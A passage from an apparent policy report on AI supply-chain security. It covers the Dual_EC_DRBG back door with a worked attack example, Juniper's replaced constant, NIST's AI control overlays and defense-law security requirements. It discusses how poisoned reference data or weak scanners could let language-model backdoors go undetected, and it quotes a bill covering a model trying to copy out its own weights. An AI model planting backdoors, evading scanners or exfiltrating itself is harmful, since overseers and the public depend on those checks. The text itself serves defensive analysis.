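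Computers make secret keys from random numbers. When an applicant opens the housing agency's website, the server generates several random numbers. It sends some openly to label the connection and uses others to create the key that encrypts the applicant's answers. The connection is safe only if nobody can work out the secret numbers from the public ones.

### How the back door works

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The expression nQ means Q added to itself n times. Computers can calculate nQ quickly even when n is enormous, but on a large curve there is no publicly known practical way to find n from Q and nQ. (It is not public whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect this problem.)

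The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. If x(A) means the first coordinate of the point A, each step consists of two calculations:

s₁ = x(s₀P)

r₁ = x(s₁Q)

The first updates the state and the second produces the output. The next step calculates s₂ = x(s₁P) and r₂ = x(s₂Q), and so on. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain the attack that this design allows. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number d such that

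P = dQ

That person sees the output r₁ and finds the point R that has it as a first coordinate. R is s₁Q, although the attacker does not know s₁. Multiplying by d gives

dR = d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The first coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state, from which the attacker can calculate all later outputs. In practice, the generator omits 16 of the 256 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 points.

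This example of the attack uses the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 17, and the point Q = (5, 1). The table gives the x-coordinates of the multiples of Q.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(nQ) | 5 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The multiples of Q repeat every 19 steps, and nQ has the same first coordinate as (19 − n)Q. The designer secretly picks d = 4 and publishes P = 4Q, which is (3, 1).

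1. The generator starts with the state 2. Since 2P = 8Q, its new state is 13.
2. It outputs x(13Q), which equals x(6Q), or 16.
3. The attacker sees 16. Two points on the curve have that first coordinate, (16, 13) and (16, 4), and either will do. Multiplying (16, 13) by 4 gives (9, 16), so the attacker predicts that the next state is 9.
4. The generator calculates 13P = 52Q = 14Q, which has the same first coordinate as 5Q. Its new state is indeed 9, and its next output is x(9Q) = 7, which the attacker already knows.

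Anyone can find d on this curve by looking for P in the list of multiples, but on the real curve the list would have about 2²⁵⁶ entries.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen also joined a larger team that tried the attack on real security software. Nobody has published the d for the standard's own points, so the team replaced P and Q with points whose d they knew. Breaking a connection took under three seconds with one version of RSA Security's BSAFE software, about an hour with another, and between one and three hours with Microsoft's software. A version of the open-source software OpenSSL had passed federal validation even though its Dual_EC_DRBG failed its self-test every time.

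### Warnings from 2004 to 2013

Two NIST employees, Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, were the 2006 standard's official authors. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, confirms that the NSA provided the method. NIST and the NSA had been developing it in parallel for a private standards committee, X9.

Don Johnson presented the method at a NIST workshop in July 2004. On October 27, Kelsey emailed him to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could be generated differently, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he "was not allowed to publicly discuss it". Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this mattered.

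In January 2005, two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom described the back door in a patent application, along with ways to avoid it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported it to the X9 committee the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and that it wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for federal validation.

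In 2006, academics pointed out a separate flaw, a slight bias in the generator's output. Releasing fewer bits at a time would have fixed this and also made the back door impractical to use. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, writes in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that the NSA called the fix unnecessary and NIST accepted that view.

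NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but the standard advised against doing so. A product also had to use the original points to get federal validation, so vendors that made the safer choice were at a commercial disadvantage.

In August 2007, Ferguson and Dan Shumow, also of Microsoft, presented the back door at a major cryptography conference. That November, the security expert Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use the method under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the method in the standard.

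On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness the two Microsoft researchers found. Within days, NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. By then, more than 50 validated products included it, and it was the default in BSAFE. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that set this default.

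NIST knew about the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG from 2005. *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived article, dates NIST's withdrawal of the method to April 21, 2014. Kelsey's 2015 presentation describes the method's removal from the standard's text as still under way.

### The intruder who replaced Juniper's Q

Juniper Networks sold devices that encrypt traffic, for example between two offices of the same organization. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the devices' software to find out how an intruder had compromised it.

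Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG in October 2008, using its own value for Q. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs. But one part of the program changed a counter that another part relied on, so the second generator never ran. In the same release, a random number that the devices sent unencrypted grew from 20 bytes to 32, which is more than the 26 or so an attacker needs.

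In 2012, somebody replaced the Q in Juniper's source code with a different one. The intruder also changed the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Juniper's official releases contained the new Q until the company announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorized code. Customers who checked that their software came from Juniper would have found nothing wrong.

Testing the random numbers would not have helped, because they look equally random with either Q. A federally accredited laboratory had certified the software as using the second generator without noticing that this generator never ran. To confirm that the attack was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought one of the devices, installed a Q whose d they knew, and decrypted the device's connections from recorded traffic.

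Juniper's first repair was to restore its old Q. It did not commit to removing the generator until after the press covered the researchers' findings. As of 2018 it had not explained how it chose the old Q, so outsiders could not tell whether somebody knew the d for that Q too.

### What is proved and what is inferred

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knows d can predict the output | Proved | The algebra above, and attacks using substitute points |
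| The NSA supplied the method and generated P and Q | Documented | Kelsey's accounts, including the NSA's reply to the X9 committee |
| The NSA knows d | Inferred | The simplest way to generate Q reveals it, but nobody has published d or shown the NSA using it |
| The NSA wanted a back door | Inferred | Press reports on leaked memos, and the NSA's rejection of a safer Q |
| An intruder replaced Juniper's Q | Documented | Juniper's announcement and a comparison of its software versions |
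| The intruder read customers' traffic | Unknown | The attack needs only recorded traffic and leaves no sign on the device |

The NSA has said little in public. Richard George, a former technical director of its defensive branch, gave an innocent explanation in a talk in May 2014. He said the NSA wanted to use the method itself and expected nobody else to choose something so ugly and slow. He had also told NIST that other users could have any parameters they liked. He challenged critics to generate their own points and show that the attack worked in practice, but the team that included Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen had posted such a demonstration the month before.

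The wish to keep existing devices eligible explains why the NSA wanted its Q in the standard, but not why Johnson could not discuss a safer one. The standard could have recommended a safer Q and still allowed the old one, because users can communicate even if their random number generators use different values of Q. A deliberate back door is therefore the most likely explanation, though not a proven one.

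NIST said it "would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard". The experts who reviewed its conduct in 2014 did not fully agree about NIST or the NSA. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a back door, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that either agency had deliberately tried to undermine the method. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven, called NIST negligent but had too little information to decide whether it was complicit.

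### The 2014 review

These three were among seven outside experts who advised NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. A NIST employee told them that the agency had asked whether the method contained a back door, when the right question was whether a standard should include a method that could contain one. NIST could have answered that second question without knowing the NSA's intentions.

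NIST had no specialist in elliptic curves at the time and relied on the NSA's expertise. Lipner found that NIST also had trouble documenting which decisions it had made and why.

Felten suggested two ways NIST could have made the method safe. It could have chosen new points at random in a public "ceremony". For example, officials could have rolled dice in front of witnesses, hashed the result and used the hash to determine Q. Nobody can steer a hash toward a point with a known d, so the public would not have needed to trust the officials. Alternatively, NIST could have added a final step that irreversibly scrambled the output, so that even someone who knew d could not recover the state.

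Felten preferred the scrambling step because it also protects users from a vendor that chooses its own points, as Juniper did. Allowing every supplier to pick its own Q would have let the supplier create a back door instead.

Lipner recommended that NIST publish no standard with constants whose origin it cannot explain. The Data Encryption Standard of the 1970s shows why. The NSA changed some of the standard's internal tables without giving a reason. Outsiders could not tell whether the changes strengthened or weakened it, and for years critics suspected sabotage. Researchers eventually discovered that the changes protected the standard against an attack method that was not yet publicly known. But the NSA also pushed for a shorter key, which did weaken the standard.

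### The rules NIST adopted in 2016

NIST (2016) set out new rules for its cryptographic publications in a document called NISTIR 7977. The table applies some of them to Dual_EC_DRBG.

| Rule | Likely effect on Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|
| Describe where the constants in a new method come from | Strong, because NIST would have had to explain Q |
| Name any agency whose employees designed a method | Useful, because the 2006 standard listed only NIST authors |
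| Publicly answer every comment on a draft | Limited, because one of the papers on the bias arrived after the deadline |
| Give the public at least 30 days to comment on a draft guideline | None, because the 2005 draft was open for about six weeks |
| Review standards regularly and publish the results | Useful, though NIST already knew of the problem in 2007 and kept the method |

NISTIR 7977 also provides for open competitions, in which researchers around the world submit designs and try to break one another's. NIST had already chosen two widely trusted standards this way, the encryption method AES and the hashing method SHA-3. A slow generator with an unexplained Q would probably have lost such a contest. Competitions take years, so NIST reserves them for certain cases, such as when experts have not agreed on the best approach.

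The law still requires NIST to consult the NSA, but NIST makes the final decision. When the rules came out, the two agencies' technical staff were meeting monthly. Kelsey told a cryptography conference in 2015 that the procedural changes might help but were "mostly" not enough. He put more faith in hiring independent experts and changing NIST's culture.

An explanation for a constant can also be misleading. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyzes an attacker who secretly knows that some elliptic curves are weak and wants one of them in a standard. The amount of computation the attacker needs depends partly on what the public will accept as a reason for choosing a curve. If one curve in a million is weak, for instance, the attacker can try about a million starting values and publish one that leads to a weak curve, with a correct account of how the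 curve follows from it. A public ceremony prevents this by giving the organizers only one try.

### What could play the role of Q in an AI standard

Q was dangerous because one party chose its value, the standard fixed it, ordinary tests could not show whether that party had chosen it honestly, and suppliers who used a different value lost their validation. Some parts of an AI standard could have the same properties. This is an inference from the Dual_EC_DRBG case, and no evidence has emerged of anyone planting a weakness in an AI security standard.

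**Reference data** is the closest match. Khilar's trigger-finding method relies on average scores from clean models. Suppose a standard supplied those models, and a dishonest contributor had trained them so that "ledger", part of the trigger in the earlier example, averaged 5.5 instead of 2. Its z would fall from 8 to 1, and every laboratory that followed the standard would miss the trigger. A poisoned reference dataset for fine-tuning would carry a similar risk.

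**A default scanner** gives an advantage to anyone who knows which backdoors it misses. A company that helped choose the scanner could put such a backdoor in its own models and get a clean report. But unlike d, this knowledge is hard to keep secret, because outsiders can test the scanner and find the same gap.

**A pass mark** is the weakest match because everyone can see it and argue about it. It could still be suspicious if, for example, a supplier lobbied to raise a scanner's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, because the supplier might know that its own model scores 0.6.

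The lessons of 2014 suggest that the standard should record who proposed each default and why, and should let a laboratory use an alternative without losing its accreditation. The alternatives also need to be checked, since a supplier that can pick any scanner will pick a lenient one. Two scanners from unrelated developers would be better than one, and an open competition between scanner developers and people who hide backdoors could help to choose them.

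It is harder to be open about test examples, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. An assessor could publish a hash of the secret examples before the test and the examples themselves afterward, so that anyone could check that the assessor had not swapped them to favor a supplier. This check would not establish that the original selection was fair, so the assessor could also draw the examples at random from a larger pool, using a public ceremony like the one Felten proposed for Q.

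NISTIR 7977 covers only cryptography, so its rule on constants does not apply to NIST's AI publications, including its current project on security controls for AI systems. NIST has sought public views on AI standards, including for its 2019 plan, but it also consulted the public about Dual_EC_DRBG and still adopted it. An AI standard would need an equivalent rule that makes NIST explain each scanner, dataset and threshold before requiring its use.

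## NIST's security controls for AI systems

In August 2025, NIST announced a plan to adapt SP 800-53, its main catalog of security requirements, to AI systems. Federal agencies use the catalog to protect their computers. By early December 2026, NIST had published an outline for one kind of AI system but no full draft for any. The outline shows how NIST writes a security requirement and how much NIST lets the organization meeting it decide.

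### How a control works

A control is a single security requirement. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the fifth revision of SP 800-53, groups hundreds of them into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SR for supply chain risk management.

SI-7, on the integrity of software, firmware and information, is a typical control. myctrl.tools' *SI-7 Software, Firmware, And Information Integrity* reproduces its text, which in shortened form is:

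- (a) Use integrity-checking tools to detect unauthorized changes to [the organization's list of software, firmware and information].
- (b) If the tools detect a change, take [the organization's list of actions].

NIST wrote the catalog for many kinds of organization, so it left the blanks to let each one decide what to protect and how. Each control has a requirement, followed by a discussion that explains it, a list of related controls, and optional additions called enhancements. In the copy published by Open Security Architecture, one enhancement to SI-7 has the organization run the check at startup, at particular events or at regular intervals.

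An agency rates the harm that a security failure would cause as low, moderate or high, then starts with the baseline for that level, which is a ready-made selection of controls from the catalog. SI-7 is in the moderate and high baselines.

An assessor then checks whether the agency does what the completed control requires. If the housing agency wrote only "operating system files" in the first blank, it could pass an assessment of SI-7 even though an intruder could replace the chatbot's weights unnoticed. NIST's discussion of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, mentions operating systems, applications, firmware and personal information but not AI models, so the agency would not learn of the omission by reading it.

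An overlay adapts controls to one kind of system. It can do this by selecting controls, changing their wording, adding guidance and filling in blanks, according to NIST's FAQ on the project. An AI overlay could therefore specify that SI-7 covers a model's weights. NIST's AI overlays will be voluntary, but an agency could bind a supplier to one through SA-4, a control in NIST's catalog that calls for security requirements in agencies' purchase contracts.

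### Three controls rewritten for the housing chatbot

SR-4, on provenance, requires an organization to keep a valid record of where certain systems, components and data came from. SR-11, on component authenticity, requires it to keep counterfeit components out and report any it finds. The table shows how an overlay might apply these two controls and SI-7 to the agency's chatbot. The wording in the table is illustrative and does not come from NIST.

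| Control | Model | Data | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Check the hash of every model file at download, at each startup and once a day | Check the hashes of the fine-tuning data before training and of the rulebook once a day | Check the chat template, the agency's standing instruction and the content filter's thresholds at each startup |
| SR-4, provenance | Record the developer, the exact version, and who quantized the model and how | Record each dataset's source, supplier, collection date and later changes | Record who wrote, approved and changed each setting, and when |
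| SR-11, authenticity | Accept only weights that the named developer signed, or a copy that somebody has successfully rebuilt from them | Accept a dataset only if its hashes match a list that its publisher signed | Accept only templates that the developer signed or the agency reviewed |

The agency also needs to fill in the second blank in SI-7, which covers what to do if a check fails. It could stop the chatbot, restore the last approved version, tell the security officer and keep the changed file for investigators.

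SI-7 adapts well to a model's weights because they are files, which the agency can hash like any others. The rulebook is harder to check because staff have to edit it whenever the rules on housing aid change. Each approved edit needs a new approved hash, or the check will raise so many false alarms that people ignore it. Checking files would miss a bit that an attacker flips in the graphics card's memory, so an agency worried about this attack would have to add the loaded weights to SI-7's first blank.

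The requirements of SR-4 depend largely on the definition of "provenance", which varies between NIST publications. SP 800-53 defines it as the chronology of a component's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. SP 800-218A, a guide for AI developers, defines it more narrowly as metadata about where data came from. Under that definition, the agency might satisfy the control by recording that it downloaded the model from Hugging Face on December 1. An overlay should adopt the SP 800-53 definition because the agency would also need to know who quantized the model and what they changed.

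Even then, the agency cannot give a full history of web pages that a developer used in pretraining but has not disclosed. The overlay should require the agency to list such gaps. Otherwise, an agency might write "web text" and call the record complete.

SR-4 would be a new obligation for many agencies. The copy of the catalog used for myctrl.tools' *SR-4 Provenance* does not include the control in any of the three security baselines.

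SR-11 is the hardest to adapt because the idea of a counterfeit comes from physical parts, such as relabeled chips. The idea fits a fake copy of a popular model, like the imitation OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found, but not an honest volunteer's quantized copy, which the agency may be unable to tell from a tampered one. Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance* lists an SR-4 enhancement, "Validate as Genuine and Not Altered", that describes the problem better because it covers tampering as well as forgery.

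### The overlay project and its January 2026 outline

The project grew out of a workshop on another NIST publication, the Cyber AI Profile. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, it responded to feedback from people at that workshop. The concept paper came out on August 14, 2025, under the project name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It proposed overlays for five uses of AI, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

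- generative AI, which creates text, images and other content
- predictive AI, such as a program that screens résumés or loan applications
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the work of AI developers

The housing chatbot is generative AI, but it may not fit the first use case neatly. In their presentation on the project, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) of NIST limited the examples to tools that an organization's own staff use, for instance to summarize documents. The housing chatbot answers the public, so anyone can type anything into it.

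Pillitteri and Vassilev also described how NIST would write an overlay. The agency would choose a use case, assess the risks, select and adapt controls, and compare them with the controls an organization already has to find gaps. Their example was model poisoning, which they defined to include hidden backdoors. They listed 11 controls that might help, including SI-7, least privilege (giving each person and program only the access it needs) and supply chain controls.

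In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It covers two examples, a system that predicts equipment failures and one that screens job candidates. NIST adapted 11 controls to show the level of detail it planned, and listed 48 more by name only. SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 are among the 48, so NIST has not yet shown how it would adapt them.

The 11 finished examples are much less specific than the table above. NIST adds to the discussion in all of them but does not change the requirement itself in any. It fills in a blank only for RA-5, on vulnerability scanning. There, NIST says the organization should scan when it deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline (the steps that prepare its data and train it), and at intervals the organization chooses.

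The nearest match to the rewritten SI-7 is CM-2, under which an organization keeps a record of a system's approved configuration. In NIST's new text, the organization "considers AI components and dynamic models in scope", along with software, data and settings. An agency that followed this advice would have an approved version to check against. But "considers" leaves an assessor little to test beyond whether somebody thought about it. Under the table's version of SI-7, an assessor could change one weight in a test copy, restart the chatbot and see whether the check detected the change.

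Some of this vagueness is reasonable in an early outline that NIST issued to get comments. NIST also cannot name files as precisely in guidance for every predictive system as it could in a rule for one chatbot. But it could fill in more of the blanks. For SI-7, it could require organizations to check all weights and settings at startup, and leave only the frequency of later checks open.

NIST assumes that an organization using the overlay has already implemented the moderate baseline, though it plans to revisit this assumption. That baseline includes SI-7, so the organization should already be running some integrity checks. The overlay needs to specify that these checks include the model. The outline also omits CM-14, an existing control that blocks the installation of unsigned software and would be a natural place to require signed models.

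NIST has missed both of its target dates for a first draft of an overlay. It originally aimed for early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target in the outline to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. The project page, last updated on October 20, still has the outline but no public draft.

| Planned volume | Subject | Latest public text |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | January 2026 outline |
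| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | January 2026 outline |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Concept paper |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Concept paper |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents | Concept paper |

NIST plans to finish its series of security controls for AI systems in 2027 if it has the resources. An agency that wants to buy a chatbot before then will have to write its own controls.

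### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) on October 20, 2026, because of the White House's September 29 executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, earlier documents are unchanged, so the concept paper and the outline still use "AI".

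The law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the new term includes the existing legal definition of AI, so the housing chatbot counts as a "super intelligence" system without having to be unusually intelligent. The order also tells the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which could change what the term covers. Wiley warns that federal wording may diverge from that of international standards, state laws and companies' own policies.

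In SP 800-53, "SI" already stands for System and Information Integrity, the family that includes SI-7. A future overlay could apply "SI-7" to "SI systems", where the two uses of "SI" would mean different things. Contracts can avoid some confusion by citing documents by number, and anyone looking for federal guidance should search for both terms.

### The documents behind the overlays

NIST chooses controls by starting with the attacks in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), finalized on March 24, 2025. The taxonomy covers evasion (inputs that fool a model), poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and adds misuse for generative systems. Each attack has a code, and each adapted control in the outline ends with the codes of the attacks it addresses.

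A draft of the new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), numbered SP 2400-102 E2026, came out on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. NIST says the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them. The overlay for agents would benefit from that index, but the January outline uses the codes from the 2025 edition. If any of those codes change, NIST will have to update the overlays.

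SP 800-218A, published in July 2024, adapts NIST's general advice on secure software development to generative AI and to powerful general-purpose models. It identifies the parts of a model most important to security and describes good practices for protecting them. NIST wants to link these practices to SP 800-53 controls in the overlay for developers. The project page still listed SP 800-218A as a source in October 2026.

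*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), released as a preliminary draft on December 16, 2025, applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, to AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes its three focus areas: securing an organization's own AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile helps managers set priorities, while the overlays are meant to give their staff instructions. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026 and held three online sessions on the text in April and May. In November, the project's renamed page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

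### Are software controls enough for AI?

NIST chose to adapt its existing catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, instead of writing a new one for AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev argued that the controls for AI "will largely be similar to those required for any type of software". Many organizations already use SP 800-53, and assessors have a companion guide for checking its controls.

The attacks of 2026 support much of this argument. Attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, and Mir2k replaced a chat template after people might already have approved the model. Controls that require no new theory of AI would have limited both attacks. Least privilege would have limited the first, and control over configuration changes would have limited the second.

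Reuse should also be quick, and sometimes it is. On July 22, 2025, NIST responded to an executive order by proposing changes to SP 800-53 on software updates, including a revision to one of SI-7's enhancements, and it released the final version about five weeks later, on August 27. The AI overlays have taken much longer, with still no public draft nearly 16 months after the concept paper.

The main objection is that controls for software can miss behavior that a model learns from data. An unauthorized change is a common reason for ordinary software to do something its programmer did not intend, but a model can learn a backdoor from a poisoned web page without anyone changing a file. The developer could sign that model, the agency could record its provenance, and both could fully meet the rewritten SI-7, SR-4 and SR-11 with the backdoor still in place.

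NIST recognized part of this problem from the start. In the concept paper, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), NIST acknowledged that AI's risks are "distinct from traditional software", particularly for model integrity, training data and misuse. It says an overlay can adapt a control to these risks, and its search for gaps will show where the existing controls fall short. In the outline, it also invited people to propose controls that SP 800-53 does not contain.

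That is a good answer in principle, but the outline does not yet put it into practice. Two of the 11 adapted controls come closest to addressing learned behavior. Under SA-15(1), on quality metrics, an organization should not deploy a model that fails its metrics, but the organization chooses the metrics. Under SI-4(2), on automated monitoring, NIST expects tools to identify attempts to poison or evade a model. Current scanners miss many backdoors, and an agency could buy a weak product and report that it had met the control. Pillitteri and Vassilev had said that AI security guidelines are often too general and that organizations need ones that assessors can apply consistently, and their criticism applies to both of these examples.

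Outside comment has focused more on the Cyber AI Profile. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the first reactions from security professionals as mixed. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni objected that the draft had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another. Ruzzi pointed out that an AI chooses some of the settings in such systems. This is a problem for the overlays too, because a control that records who approved each setting only works if someone approved it. NIST plans an overlay for groups of agents, but only in the last volume of the series.

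Reusing SP 800-53 still seems the right place to start, provided that NIST fills in the important blanks and adds a control for learned behavior. Such a control might read:

- Before deployment, and after any change to the model, its data or its settings, test the exact version in use on [questions typical of its work] and on [attempts to trigger hidden behavior]. Record the error rates, and do not deploy the system if they exceed [limits set before the test].

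For the housing chatbot, the first blank could be 500 eligibility questions with answers that caseworkers have checked. The second could be the suspicious phrases that two unrelated scanners returned, each added to some of the same questions. An assessor could confirm the result by rerunning a random sample, without needing access to the developer's training data.

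## Section 1513 and security requirements in defense contracts

NIST's overlays will be voluntary, but defense contractors may have to meet similar requirements. In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. The act became law on December 18, 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the requirements, and it has suspended the outside inspections that could have enforced them.

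### What the law covers

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to any AI or machine learning system the department acquires, along with "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it. These include the source code, weights, development data, details of the development methods, and software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy. Evaluation software belongs on the list because someone who tampers with a backdoor scanner can get a bad model approved without touching the model. Congress did not mention chat templates or packages such as LiteLLM, but "all associated components" is broad enough to include them.

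The law applies to a company only if it has an agreement with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI. Suppose a military housing office hires a contractor to build a chatbot like the housing agency's, and the contractor downloads an open model that a volunteer has quantized. The contractor has to meet the requirements, but the volunteer and the model's developer do not, because neither has an agreement with the department. Although the law covers the weights they produced, the Pentagon can influence the volunteer and developer only through the contractor, for example by making it show who quantized the model and how.

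### Theft, tampering and the cost of delay

Congress asked for a framework that covers all relevant aspects of AI security, including insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. The framework must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The clause on insiders mentions only the department's own workforce, so sabotage by an employee of the company that developed a model, like the intern at ByteDance, would have to come under the clause on tampering.

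Security has to be proportional to the harm that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. Theft and tampering can call for different protection. The housing chatbot's open weights don't need protection from theft, because anyone can download them, but an altered copy could turn families away. For a developer's unreleased model, theft may be the greater danger. A framework that rated both dangers on a single scale might require the housing contractor to restrict access to public files, or might not require it to protect them at all.

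The strictest requirements apply to the most capable AI systems that attackers are likely to want. Contractors must protect these systems to a standard similar to that for national security systems, the government's category for systems used in intelligence, weapons, military command and similar work. However, a model's capability is a poor guide to the damage it could do. A small program that helps choose targets may be much less capable than a general chatbot but far more dangerous if someone alters it. The Pentagon would have to protect that program under the general rule on proportional security.

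Congress also told the secretary of defense to weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. The Pentagon had already said in its AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). But Kraus considered cybersecurity one area of AI safety on which Congress and the Pentagon agreed.

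The Pentagon should weigh each requirement separately. Checking the hashes of the housing chatbot's files would delay its launch by minutes, scanning the weights for backdoors might take a day, and waiting for an outside assessor could take months. If the Pentagon weighed all three together, it could reject the quick requirements because of the slow one.

### Section 1512 and the 2026 deadlines

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy for securing AI. The policy has to address supply chain attacks, tampering with models and "model serialization attacks", which use malicious model files like the malicious pickle files found on Hugging Face. It also has to set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems. The department also had to report to Congress by August 31 on how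 well its existing practices worked and on the risks from AI software that staff use without permission.

(Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under section 1512, but in the law itself those words are in section 1513.)

Section 1513 has no deadline for the framework. As the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the section required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees by June 16.

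It is unclear whether the Pentagon met any of these deadlines. Three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still due. The law does not require the department to publish the report or the progress update, so it may since have sent both to Congress without releasing them.

Meanwhile, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on June 2 that deals with what happens when security fails. U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "covered incident" to include:

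- theft of a model's weights, including an attempt by the model itself to copy them out
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could reasonably affect a model supplied to the department
- poisoning or unauthorized alteration of training data, model checkpoints, system prompts or safety filters
- discovery of a backdoor or other serious vulnerability.

This list would cover nearly every attack on models, data and software described earlier, including the compromise of LiteLLM. But the bill defines a "covered contractor" as a company that develops or provides a frontier model, meaning a large model that the secretary designates as important to national security. A contractor that built a housing chatbot on a small open model would probably not meet this definition, even if it had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM.

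For the riskiest military uses, such as support for lethal targeting, the bill would also require realistic testing and written approval from a very senior official before deployment. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense act. Kraus notes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defense act, so the act is probably the bill's best route into law.

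### How the requirements become binding

Section 1513 does not bind any company directly. Four things have to happen first:

1. The Pentagon writes the framework.
2. It amends its purchasing regulations, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or takes "other similar action".
3. A contracting officer puts the resulting clause into a contract, and a company accepts it to get the work.
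4. Someone checks whether the company does what the clause requires.

Congress told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's SP 800 series for the framework where feasible. That could include the security controls for AI systems once NIST finishes them. Congress also told the Pentagon to build the framework on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defense contractors.

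CMMC's history suggests that this could take years. Crowell & Moring trace the program to the defense act for fiscal year 2020, which became law in December 2019. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon established CMMC in 2020 and simplified it in 2024 after concerns about its complexity. It finalized the program's main rule in October 2024 (Greenberg Traurig, *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*) and published the rule for contract clauses on September 10, 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *Finally, The CMMC Final Rule*, 2025). The first phase began two months later.

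That was almost six years after the law passed. At the same pace, AI requirements under section 1513 would reach contracts in late 2031. The Pentagon could move faster because CMMC now exists. The words "other similar action" may also let it write requirements into important contracts before it finishes a general rule.

### The three levels of CMMC

CMMC protects two kinds of government information on contractors' computers. Federal contract information is nonpublic information that the government provides or a company produces under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and could include the personal records of families who apply for military housing.

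The table shows who was meant to assess each level and what has applied since July 2026, based on Department of War's *About CMMC* and guidance from the law firm Troutman (2026). (The Department of War is a secondary name that the Department of Defense adopted in 2025.)

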